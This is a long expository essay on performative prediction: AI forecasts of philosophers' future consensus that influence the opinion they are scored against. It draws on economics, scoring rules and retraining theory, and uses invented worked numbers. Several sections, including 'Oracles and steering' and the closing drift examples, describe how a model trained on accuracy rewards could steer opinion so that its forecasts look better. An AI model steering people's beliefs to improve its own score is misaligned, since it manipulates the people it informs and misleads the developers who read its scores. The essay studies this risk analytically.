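# Performative prediction when AI forecasts shape the consensus they predict

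## What is a forecast of philosophical consensus, and how can it change what it predicts?

A consensus forecast predicts what share of a group, such as professional philosophers, will accept a claim at a later date. An example is "Forty per cent of philosophers will reject free will in 2035." Such forecasts might offer a way to train AI models in philosophy, where nobody can look up the right answer. But people react to forecasts. If enough philosophers consult an AI model about where their field is heading, its answer influences where the field goes. Machine learning researchers call a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts a performative prediction.

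### Why philosophy has no answer key

Developers train AI models in mathematics and programming largely by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and training reinforces whatever produced the correct attempts. The method needs a checker, and one exists for formal proofs and code.

Philosophers also test their theories, but against a less definite standard. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A philosopher proposes an analysis of a concept, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and tests it on difficult cases. Conflicting intuitions about those cases count against the analysis, but the philosopher may also reject an intuition to keep an attractive principle. The goal is a "reflective equilibrium" in which principles and intuitions fit together, though two careful people can reach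 different ones. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suspects that this makes philosophy harder to evaluate than other fields where evidence is scarce. Political forecasters must wait for events but can practise on short-range or past questions, whereas no such event ever settles a question in ethics.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, made the point in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) by comparing philosophy to hands, which image generators of the time drew with six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, just as good philosophy is. But developers can photograph more hands, and anyone can spot a bad one at a glance, whereas nobody can produce good philosophy to order or quickly tell whether a model is getting better at it. The obvious fallback is to pay philosophers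 to grade the model's essays, but in a reply to Carlsmith's essay, Dai objected that human grades do not seem safe once a system far more capable than the graders is maximizing them.

Some philosophers deny that their subject is so unusual. Timothy Williamson, formerly professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, if he is right and AI can automate the sciences, it can automate philosophy too, though the post considers Dai more likely to be right. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, adds that people know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not begin five minutes ago with the appearance of age. Both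 arguments give reasons to think that an AI could become good at philosophy, but neither provides a checker to train it with.

### Later agreement as a stand-in

A program can check a forecast against a survey result. A developer could therefore ask a model how many philosophers will say in 2040 that some AI systems are conscious, instead of asking whether this is true, and reward the model for coming close. The hope is that philosophical opinion tends to move towards the better-supported view, so that predicting it requires the model to learn which arguments last.

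The writings closest to this proposal each describe part of it, but none sets out the whole procedure, from choosing the questions to assigning the reward. The field is small. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why virtually nobody else was working on whether AI would be competent at philosophy.

The oldest part of the idea comes from the economist Robin Hanson and does not involve AI. *Intellectual Prestige Futures* recalls a proposal, restated in 2014, that research patrons subsidize betting markets on abstract statements, which would be judged by a distant future consensus if one had formed. Hanson came to fear that academics care more about prestige than intellectual progress, so he redesigned the bets around individual scholars, whom historians would rank long after their deaths. Investors can benefit from the long wait because a dollar growing at 7% a year becomes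 a million dollars in 204 years, enough to pay historians for a lot of work. But the wait is impractical for training an AI model, which requires many scored answers soon.

One way to avoid the wait is to test forecasts on the past. Owain Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, proposes training models only on text written before a chosen date, such as 2019 or 1900, and then checking their forecasts against what happened next. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) also presents models trained on old data as a way to test long-range forecasting. Evans discusses world events and scientific inventions, but the method also applies to philosophy. A model trained on nothing later than 1950 could predict what moral philosophers would accept in 1990. Keeping the later decades out of the training text is difficult, since even a library's catalogue entry for an old book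 can reveal later information. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) addressed the related problem of predicting judgments that people reach only slowly, after analysis, research and discussion. A consensus forecast predicts such judgments for a whole profession over many years.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the closest thing to a working version, *ProgressGym*, which deals with moral values in general. They trained 18 language models on 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, two sizes for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of each period. They summarized a model's values as 19 numbers calculated from its answers to moral questions. In a task called PG-Predict, an AI system observes the preferences of successive centuries and earns reward when its own values resemble those of later ones. The formula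 favours foresight because, for each century, it adds the system's best match with that century or any after it, so a match with a late century can count many more times than a match with an early one.

PG-Predict gives the AI system no influence over anybody, because the next century's values come from historical texts. In a companion task, PG-Coevolve, the researchers retrain the human stand-ins on the AI system's outputs, which shifts the stand-ins' values. But the score compares the shifted stand-ins with the values in the real historical texts, which the AI system cannot change. A forecaster of the real 2040 would have no such independent record and could be scored only against opinion it had helped to form.

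Carlsmith's essay comes closest to discussing later consensus as a signal for philosophy. Carlsmith is sceptical, writing that we can learn how ethical thinking changes and where agreement forms, but that whether the agreement is right is a different question, and that such points of consensus feel much less like "ground truth". Bentham's Bulldog surveys ways to train AI in philosophy but does not include predicting consensus. One plan in the survey is to have philosophers grade a first generation of AI models, which then grade their successors. Another, credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, is to test different styles of reasoning on questions whose answers can be checked, then rely on the most successful style for questions whose answers can't.

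What philosophers come to believe may also differ from what ideal inquiry would conclude, which no survey can measure. This idealized conclusion resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains as roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves perfectly.

### One forecast, from question to score

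Suppose that in 2027 a developer asks a model what share of philosophers will accept, in 2040, that some AI systems are conscious. Somebody first has to decide whether "some AI systems" means those of 2027 or those of 2040, whether people who merely lean towards yes count, and who the philosophers are. The last choice is awkward. In a reply to Carlsmith, Dai argues that traditions of philosophy disagree so much that a developer must either favour one of them or somehow represent them all, and finds neither acceptable. In this example, the developer settles for members of university philosophy departments, and for a survey like the PhilPapers polls, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers questioned professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020.

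The model forecasts that 50% will accept the claim and gives two pages of reasons. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The developer publishes the answer, newspapers report it, and philosophers argue about it, often while consulting the same model. In 2040 the survey finds that 40% accept the claim. The developer scores the forecast by squaring the gap between prediction and result, so a perfect forecast scores zero and a worse one scores higher. Here the gap is 0.10 and the penalty is 0.01.

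Now suppose that only 30% would have said yes without the forecast. The model's answer would then have been off by 20 points, and its penalty would have been 0.04. The reaction to the forecast halved the error and cut the penalty by three quarters. Nobody can learn this from the 2040 survey, because 30% is the result it would have had if the developer had kept the answer private. A question about 2029 could be scored sooner, but it would have the same problem.

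The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the general pattern in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He imagined a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, and they hurry to withdraw their money. Because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the bank runs out and fails, which makes the rumour true. Merton's definition requires the prediction to be false at first, but people now commonly call any forecast self-fulfilling if it helps to bring about its own truth. A self-defeating forecast helps to bring about its own failure. The survey forecast could equally be self-defeating. A published 50% might alarm philosophers who regard machine consciousness as a confusion, and they might argue against it so effectively that the survey finds 15%. A forecast that turns out accurate after everyone has reacted to it is called a fixed point.

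The rumour ruined the bank, but a forecast of the survey can change how many philosophers believe that a machine is conscious without changing anything about the machine. This difference matters for training.

### Four routes from forecast to survey

The forecast can affect the survey's results if readers defer to it, if the arguments published with it persuade them, if it changes what researchers work on, or if later models train on it. These effects call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

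Deference means adopting a view because a source holds or predicts it, without assessing the reasons for it. A forecast can prompt deference even if it gives only a number. For example, a specialist in medieval logic who has never thought about machine consciousness might read that half the profession will soon accept it, and tick "lean towards yes". Some philosophers already use AI, and Leiter (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, objected to colleagues' enthusiasm for it. Consulting several models may not give a reader much of a second opinion. In a comparison of AI models' philosophical views with those of philosophers, reported by Northeastern University, even models with very different public images, such as Claude and Grok, were surprisingly close to each other.

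Persuasion works through the two pages of reasons. Here the reader does assess something, and may end up with a better view than before, but the model chooses which reasons to give and how to put them. Carlsmith describes an AI system that can predict that a person will give one answer if it presents a question one way, and a different answer if it presents the question another way. Such a system may have no neutral way to explain its forecast. The survey also wouldn't show whether the arguments were good, because, as Forethought points out, it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

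A forecast can also redirect research without directly changing anyone's mind. Hanson's proposals depend on this. *More Academic Prestige Futures* argues that if academics came to accept a better estimate of who contributes to progress, they would feel pressure to hand out publications, jobs and grants accordingly. In the 2040 example, a foundation that reads "50%" sets up a programme on AI consciousness, departments hire for it, and doctoral students choose the topic. Thirteen years later, some of the people answering the survey are different. The direction of the effect is hard to guess, because well-funded researchers may also discover the best objections.

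The forecast's slowest influence is through the training of later models. The forecast, the news reports and the essays for and against it all end up on the internet, where developers collect text to train the next generation of models. A student in 2035 who has never heard of the 2027 forecast asks a newer model about machine consciousness and gets an answer influenced by it. Qiu and colleagues warn of a similar loop for moral values, in which models learn the views in human text and then reinforce them in their users. This influence is also the hardest to trace, because the student and the newer model's developer may not know that the original forecast exists.

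### Oracles and steering

Each of these routes starts with an answer to a question, so a forecast can change the consensus even if it comes from an oracle. In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. It cannot spend money, send messages or run programs on its own account, which rules out many kinds of harm but not this effect. Removing the system's preferences would not prevent the effect either. *The Scientist AI*, published by the AI safety organization LawZero, describes a predictor modelled on an idealized scientist, which would care no more about outcomes than the laws of physics do. Such a predictor would have no preference about whether half of all philosophers believed in machine consciousness, but its forecast would still influence their views if they trusted it.

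This kind of influence is a side effect, whereas steering means choosing a forecast because its effect on opinion improves the score. A model can steer without holding any view about consciousness or intending anything in a human sense, because training that rewards accurate forecasts can favour whatever made them accurate. The usual scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecast does not affect the outcome. In the example, the model forecast 50% and the survey found 40%. If the model's two pages of reasons had persuaded another five in every hundred philosophers, the penalty would have fallen from 0.01 to 0.0025, and the developer would have recorded an improvement in forecasting.

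## Can a public forecast be accurate if people react to it?

Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts of philosophical opinion only makes sense if a forecast can still be right after philosophers have read it. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the same worry in economics to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would change the activity it described and so become wrong. Correcting the forecast does not obviously help. If publishing a price of 10 pushes the price to 8, publishing 8 instead may push it to 9, and the economist might have to keep correcting the forecast indefinitely.

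Two 1954 papers responded to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied elections. They proved that, under conditions they considered normal, there is at least one forecast that will still come true after people react to its publication.

### A pencil line across a square

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the people affected never hear about. They assumed that the forecaster can make a perfect private prediction and knows how people would react to any public one. These assumptions set aside the ordinary difficulties of forecasting and left only the question of whether people's reactions could make an accurate public prediction impossible.

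In Simon's elections, a forecast could shift votes towards the leading party or towards a trailing one. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues call the first shift the bandwagon effect and the second the underdog effect in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. Philosophers who read a consensus forecast might likewise join the predicted majority or resist it.

Let r be the forecast share of philosophers who will accept a claim, and let f(r) be the share who accept it after seeing the forecast. The forecast is accurate if f(r) = r, which means that r is a fixed point of f. On a graph with r along the bottom and f(r) up the side, both from 0 to 1, f is a curve inside a square. Its fixed points are where it meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

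At the left edge, the forecast is 0 and the result cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, the forecast is 1 and the result cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. Simon's argument, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, is that an unbroken curve from one edge to the other must touch the diagonal if it stays inside the square.

To prove this, let g(r) = f(r) − r, the gap between result and forecast. Then g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. If f is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, g is continuous too. By the intermediate value theorem, g must then equal zero for some r between 0 and 1 inclusive, and at that point f(r) = r. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several forecasts at once, such as forecasts on ten philosophical questions where the answer to one affects opinion on the others.

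The proof refutes only the claim that people's reactions must falsify every public forecast. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) reproduces the original conclusion, in which Grunberg and Modigliani say that their argument does not address whether private prediction is possible. In philosophy, private prediction is most of the work, because a forecaster would have to know which arguments will persuade people over the next decade or more.

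### Reactions that jump

Suppose that, of every 100 philosophers, 20 will accept a claim and 10 will reject it whatever the forecast. (The numbers in this and the later examples are invented.) The other 70 are contrarians, who accept the claim only if they expect it to remain a minority view. If the forecast is below 50%, 90 philosophers accept the claim. If it is 50% or more, only 20 do. No forecast is accurate, because the curve jumps over the diagonal at 50% without touching it. The best forecast, 50%, misses by 30 points.

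Now suppose that the 70 are conformists, who accept the claim only if they expect at least half the profession to accept it. The curve now jumps up instead, from 20% to 90%, and forecasts of 20% and 90% are both accurate. A curve that jumps only upwards always has a fixed point, because it must pass from above the diagonal to below it, and it cannot do that by jumping up. Even a sudden bandwagon therefore cannot make accurate forecasting impossible, but people reacting against the forecast can make it impossible.

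*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) collects objections from critics of the 1954 papers who argue that real reactions are rarely continuous. One, from Aubert, is that voters come in whole numbers, so in a town with ten voters, a candidate can win 60% or 70% of the vote but not 62.4%. The cosmologist John Barrow similarly wrote in a 1998 letter that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". This is mathematically correct but makes little difference to a forecaster. If the reaction otherwise follows a smooth curve, the result differs from the curve's fixed point only by rounding, which is at most 5 percentage points with ten voters and 0.05 with a thousand.

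Bigger jumps occur when many people treat the same number as special. Henshel's example is a shop that charges $39.99 because many customers would refuse to pay $40. For philosophers, the special number might be 50%, the threshold for a majority view.

Øfsti and Østerberg add that the public sees rounded forecasts, which matters when the curve is steep. Suppose the 70 contrarians switch at points spread evenly between 49% and 51%, instead of all at 50%. The curve is now continuous and crosses the diagonal at about 50.14%, so a forecast of that value would be accurate. But if newspapers round it to 50% and philosophers react to the rounded figure, 55% of them accept the claim, and the published forecast is wrong by 5 points.

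Henshel suspected that the theorem might not apply to anything in the real world. Harel concludes more cautiously that continuity fails in many cases, and that each one must then be checked to see whether an accurate forecast exists. Harel's view fits surveys of philosophers better, because a large miss requires many of them to turn against the forecast at almost the same figure. But even continuity may not be enough when the outcome is uncertain. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

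### Readers who are hard to predict

Some readers may want the forecast to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this case to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show a coin before the other chooses, and they thought it unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees and gives the example of a government economist who controls the price of wheat. Growers might produce less than the economist predicted, losing money that year, so that the shortage discredits the economist and leads the government to raise the price.

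Philosophers who dislike AI forecasts could have a similar motive, but they could cause only a limited error. Suppose 54% of the profession will accept a claim whatever the forecast, and another 10% have agreed to wait for the forecast and then answer in whatever way makes it wrong. That 10% can produce any result from 54% to 64%, so they can always make an exact forecast wrong, but a forecast of 59% will miss by at most 5 points. That may be good enough for a developer who scores forecasts by how close they come.

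Forecasters have a harder time accounting for readers who respond by inventing something new. In another of Harel's examples, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth and that no existing technology can stop it, and the announcement prompts an engineer to invent one that does. Philosophers do something similar when they answer an unwelcome view with a new argument. To predict the effect of that argument, a forecaster might have to think of it first. Harel accepts that people also invent things without being prompted by a forecast, so this difficulty affects private predictions too, although publication gives people another reason to invent.

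Even if the reaction is smooth and predictable, an accurate forecast may exist that no forecaster ever finds. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that finding it in the 1954 model requires knowing the whole reaction curve, including how much people will believe the forecast. A forecast that would be accurate if everybody trusted the forecaster may be wrong if only half do.

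### Buck's reflexive predictions

The philosopher Roger Buck accepted the theorem and, in 1963, tried to define which predictions it covered. In his example, which Harel quotes, an economist predicts a wheat surplus and a sharp fall in the price of wheat. Growers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the surplus never appears and the price may even rise.

Buck called a prediction reflexive if it met four conditions. First, whether it came true depended on whether it was published. Second, publication was necessary for people to form the beliefs that affected the outcome. Third, people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it. Fourth, something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

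This definition leaves out much of what matters for consensus forecasts. Publishing the earlier forecast of 50% for machine consciousness raised the result from 30% to 40%, but Buck would not have counted the forecast as reflexive, because it would have been false either way. The definition excludes readers who accept the model's arguments but never believe its forecast, and students influenced by a later model trained on that forecast. Also, once everybody expects AI forecasts to influence opinion, their influence is no longer abnormal or unexpected. The broader term, performative prediction, suits the subject better.

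*Reflexive Prediction*, a reply by Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), argues that Buck also misread the theorem. He thought an accurate public forecast was possible if repeated corrections, each allowing for the reaction to the one before, settled on a value. But an accurate forecast can exist even if the corrections never settle. If a profession were so contrary that f(r) = 1 − r, a forecast of 60% would lead to a result of 40%, a corrected forecast of 40% would lead to 60%, and the corrections would alternate forever. Yet a forecast of 50% would be exactly right. The distinction also matters for a model that developers retrain after each survey, because retraining resembles Buck's series of corrections.

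### One accurate forecast

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that machine learning researchers usually study models that make separate predictions about many individuals. A consensus forecast is a single number for a whole group, like the forecasts of 1954, so one curve is enough to describe the reaction to it. The simplest useful curve is a straight line:

f(r) = (1 − w)b + wr

Here b is the baseline opinion, the share of philosophers who would accept the claim if the forecast had no influence. The influence weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast pulls opinion towards itself. If w is 0.4, the result is the same as if 40 of every 100 philosophers split in the proportions the forecast gave and the other 60 split as they would have without it.

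The fixed points satisfy f(r) = r, which simplifies to (1 − w)r = (1 − w)b, so r = b as long as w is less than 1. With b = 0.6 and w = 0.4, the only accurate forecast is 0.6. A forecast of 0.5 produces a result of 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56.

In this model, the accurate public forecast is the same as the accurate private one, so the forecaster does not need to know w. In the 2040 example, where b = 0.3 and w = 0.5, only a forecast of 30% would have come exactly true. However, influence shrinks the measured error to (1 − w)(b − r). At w = 0.95, a forecast of 90% for a claim with a baseline of 60% produces a result of 88.5%, so the forecast appears to miss by only 1.5 points even though it is 30 points from the baseline.

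If w reaches 1, every forecast is accurate, even one from a forecaster who knows nothing about philosophy. Palacio-Vera reaches a similar result for groups made up entirely of "trackers", people who do what they expect others to do. If the trackers fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when a private one cannot.

### Three accurate forecasts

People may ignore a view until it seems to be gaining ground and then join it quickly. Some extra points in the forecast then have more effect than others, so the response is no longer a straight line. Suppose again that 20 of every 100 philosophers will accept a claim regardless of the forecast and 10 will reject it regardless. The other 70 are trackers. Each accepts the claim once the forecast passes a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 35% and 65%.

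The result is a bandwagon curve. For forecasts up to 0.35, f(r) is 0.2. It then rises in a straight line to 0.9 at r = 0.65 and stays there. The rising part has a slope of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, so there f(r) = 0.2 + (7/3)(r − 0.35).

On the lower flat part the result is always 0.2, so a forecast of 0.2 is accurate. Likewise, a forecast of 0.9 is accurate on the upper flat part. On the rising part, setting f(r) = r and multiplying by 3 gives 3r = 0.6 + 7r − 2.45. This simplifies to 4r = 1.85, so a forecast of r = 0.4625 is also accurate. The table below compares this curve with the straight line for b = 0.6 and w = 0.4.

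| Forecast | Result on the straight line | Result on the bandwagon curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 48% | 20% |
| 46.25% | 54.5% | 46.25% |
| 50% | 56% | 55% |
| 60% | 60% | 78.3% |
| 90% | 72% | 90% |

The curve is steep around the middle fixed point, so a small error in the forecast causes a larger change in the result. A forecast of 50% is less than 4 points too high but produces a result almost 9 points higher.

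The curve shows how many philosophers accept the claim after seeing a forecast, so it does not determine the baseline, which is the share who would accept it without one. Suppose the baseline is 30%. A forecaster who predicts this correctly in private and then publishes it gets a result of 20%, and so appears to be off by 10 points. A published forecast of 20%, 46.25% or 90% would be exactly right, but each moves acceptance away from 30%.

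Economists encountered multiple self-consistent outcomes again in the 1980s in work on "sunspot" equilibria, which *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) describes as a return of the ideas of 1954. The name comes from the possibility that something as irrelevant as sunspots could decide the outcome if everybody expected it to. A trusted forecast could decide the outcome in the same way. In an example from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an AI model predicts a fall in the stock market, and investors respond by selling, which causes the fall. Even investors who would all prefer a rising market may find it rational to sell if they expect the others to.

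In an online discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one participant suggests reserving "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases with at least two possible fixed points, and adds that a case with only one is probably safer. On the straight line, a forecaster who wants to be exactly right must announce the baseline. On the bandwagon curve, a forecaster who knows the philosophers and their reactions perfectly still has three forecasts to choose from. All three earn a perfect score under the squared penalty, though other scoring rules can favour one over another. The forecaster therefore cannot use accuracy alone to decide whether to announce the future in which a fifth of philosophers accept the claim or the one in which nine tenths do.

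## What happens when a model is retrained on opinions it has influenced?

The forecaster in the bandwagon example knew exactly how philosophers would react. A developer would not know this. When the model's predictions stopped matching the data, the developer would probably follow the usual practice of retraining it on the latest survey, then publish a new forecast and repeat the process after each new survey. Each survey would then include the reaction to the previous forecast. Whether and where the forecasts settle depends on how strongly opinion reacts and how long the reaction lasts.

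### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) sets out the standard theory of this loop, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed the field in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. In performative prediction, the source of the data changes with the model, whereas in ordinary machine learning the source is fixed and the developer looks for the model that best fits the data.

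The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of the data after people have reacted to the model with those parameters. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the model's penalty on a single data point z. For a forecast about one claim, θ can simply be the forecast r, and D(r) describes the survey answers that follow it. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own publication produces:

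PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it fits the data it produced at least as well as any other model does, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. The test for stability compares all models on that same data, even though a different model would have produced different data.

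Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin whose odds shift towards the forecast. The coin's numbers can be chosen so that it follows the straight line from the previous section, with a baseline b of 0.6 and an influence weight w of 0.4. Suppose each philosopher's answer is one toss, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and each answer. A forecast of 60% is stable because it leads 60% of philosophers to say yes, and no other forecast fits those answers better. Its average penalty is 0.24. A forecast of 80% leads only 68% to say yes, but its average penalty is 0.232, the lowest possible, because individual answers are easier to predict when the profession is less evenly split. If the developer scores the forecast only against the overall share, as in the 2040 example, 60% is both stable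 and optimal.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, when w is 1 on the straight line, every forecast comes true, but a forecast of 50% splits the profession evenly and so has the highest average penalty, 0.25.

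### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how much people react. If the parameters change by some amount, the data distribution shifts by at most ε times that amount. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change. The strong convexity γ is the loss's minimum curvature, so when γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best fit.

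Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is less than 1, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

For a single forecast with a squared penalty, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. On the straight line, ε equals w, which is 0.4. Suppose the first forecast is 90%. The survey result is 72%, so the developer publishes 72% next. The next two survey results are 64.8% and 61.92%, and the forecasts continue towards 60%. The distance from 60% shrinks from 30 points to 12, 4.8 and then 1.92.

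The theory also shows that if the loss changes by at most L_z when a data point changes by one unit, stable and optimal models are at most 2L_zε/γ apart. For the philosophers' yes-or-no answers, L_z is 1, so the limit is 0.4, or 40 points. The actual distance, from 60% to 80%, is 20 points.

These guarantees depend on the loss as well as on people's reactions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the loss has no curvature and the model's parameter jumps between −1 and 1 forever as it is retrained, however weak the model's influence is. They also simulated a bank that repeatedly retrained a credit-scoring model while applicants adjusted their finances to get better scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could adjust only a little, but did not settle when they could adjust a lot.

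Surveying only some philosophers adds sampling error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on large enough samples still gets close to the stable model if ε is less than half of γ/β, and the example's 0.4 meets this stricter condition. But the respondents may also react to the model's predictions differently from other philosophers. In the worst case that Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider in *Performative Learning Theory*, the people in the sample fulfil the prediction while the wider population defies it. Something similar could happen if the philosophers who answered surveys were also those who consulted the AI model most often.

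When forecasts strongly influence opinion, retraining corrects their errors slowly. If w is 0.9, the forecasts still approach 60%, but reducing an error of 30 points to 3 takes 22 rounds. The PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020 were 11 years apart, and at that interval 22 rounds would take 242 years.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) gives a shortcut for finding the baseline after only two surveys. In the straight-line example, the first three forecasts were 90%, 72% and 64.8%. They fell by 18 points and then by 7.2, so the strength of influence, w, is 7.2 / 18 = 0.4. Subtracting the forecast's contribution from the first survey result leaves 0.72 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and dividing that by 1 − w, or 0.6, gives the baseline of 60%. However, Hardt shows that this method isolates the influence only if the baseline and the strength of influence stay constant, which they probably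 would not between surveys a decade apart.

Hardt's main result concerns influence so strong that ordinary retraining would never settle. Hardt uses "stable signal" to mean the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. If any exists, retraining can still find its direction, provided the developer adds a large enough penalty for large predictions. This preserves the ranking of the predictions but not their size. In the straight-line example, such a penalty could make the forecast settle at 22.5% instead of 60%. That might not matter to a video site that only needs to rank videos, but a consensus forecast needs an accurate number.

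Philosophers also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as new arguments or experiments. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study the case where a share α of the data comes from a changing source that the model cannot affect. If α never falls below one half, the permitted sensitivity doubles. Retraining then follows a moving stable point, but stays close to it only if the point moves slowly.

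When the baseline rises in a straight line, strong influence can hide how far the forecasts have fallen behind it. Suppose the influence w is 0.9 and the baseline rises by one point each round. The retrained forecasts end up 10 points below the baseline. But they also hold opinion back, so the survey result is 9 points below the baseline and each forecast misses it by only one point. With no influence, the forecasts would also miss the survey result by one point, but opinion would keep up with the baseline.

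### When the starting point matters

The steep part of the bandwagon curve from the previous section has a slope of 7/3, so the condition that ε is less than 1 fails. Retraining still settles, but where it settles depends on the first forecast. A first forecast of 50% is followed by 55%, 66.7% and 90%, while a first forecast of 45% is followed by 43.3%, 39.4%, 30.4% and 20%. The 5-point difference at the start grows to 70 points, and in both cases the final forecast is exactly right.

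The middle fixed point, 46.25%, separates forecasts that end at 20% from those that end at 90%. It is called performatively stable because retraining on the opinion it produces returns the same forecast. But "stable" is misleading here, because each round multiplies any small error by 7/3. A rounding error in a survey could determine which endpoint the forecasts reach.

When people react against the forecast, there may be no forecast at which retraining can settle. In the earlier example with 70 contrarians, 90% of philosophers accept the claim if the forecast is below 50%, and 20% accept it otherwise. A model retrained on the latest survey then alternates between forecasts of 20% and 90%, each wrong by 70 points.

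If the developer always publishes the average of all past survey results, the forecasts stop alternating and settle around 50%. The results still jump between 20% and 90%, so each forecast misses by 30 or 40 points, but no fixed forecast would have fitted those same results better.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a general version of this. It considers "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A developer who picks at random among the models such an algorithm has produced gets a stable mixture, however the population reacts. This eases the worry that retraining will run out of control, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the contrarian forecasts are stable in this sense and still miss by at least 30 points.

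Randomizing also avoids a computational problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. This difficulty applies to models with many parameters. For a single forecast with a continuous reaction curve, a developer could try different values and narrow the range, but each trial would require publishing a forecast and waiting for a survey.

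### When opinion persists

So far, we have assumed that opinion depends only on the latest forecast and the baseline. But a philosopher persuaded by a forecast in 2027 may still hold the view in 2037, after everybody has forgotten the forecast.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extended the theory to populations with memory. It replaced D(θ) with a transition map, Tr(d; θ), which gives the next distribution of data from the current one, d, and the published model. Retraining now has to settle on a stable pair, a model and a distribution that each leave the other unchanged. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) instead gives memory to individuals, so each person's next response depends on their last one and on the current model.

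Brown and colleagues also needed a stricter condition. They used ε to limit the effects of both the model and past data, and proved that retraining settles if ε(1 + β/γ) is less than 1. For a squared penalty, this means ε must be less than one half. In one of their examples with ε between one half and 1, the predictions never settle, although they would at the same ε if the population had no memory.

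Partial memory may slow retraining without changing where it ends up. Suppose that in each round opinion keeps 80% of its previous value and takes the other 20% from the straight line with b = 0.6 and w = 0.4. If opinion and the forecast both start at 90%, retraining still moves opinion towards 60%, but after ten rounds it is 8.4 points above that level. Without memory, the gap would be almost zero by then.

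Brown and colleagues also studied groups that react at different speeds. The fastest group responds to the current model, the next fastest to the previous model, and so on. Philosophy might work this way if some philosophers read the forecasts directly and others encountered them later through colleagues and students. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this case under the original condition, that ε is less than γ/β. The developer can also wait for every group to catch up before retraining, which may require less retraining but takes more time.

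In all these cases, something pulls opinion back. Suppose instead that opinion persists completely, so that each survey result becomes the next baseline. Let w be 0.4 again, and suppose that 60% of philosophers accept the claim at first. If every forecast is 5 points above current opinion, the first forecast is 65% and the survey result is 62%. The next forecast is 67% and the result is 64%. Opinion rises by 2 points a round, reaching 80% after ten rounds. Each forecast misses by only 3 points, so its squared penalty is 0.0009.

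Stronger influence makes opinion drift faster and the forecasts look more accurate. If w is 0.9, the same 5-point bias moves opinion by 4.5 points a round, and each forecast misses by half a point.

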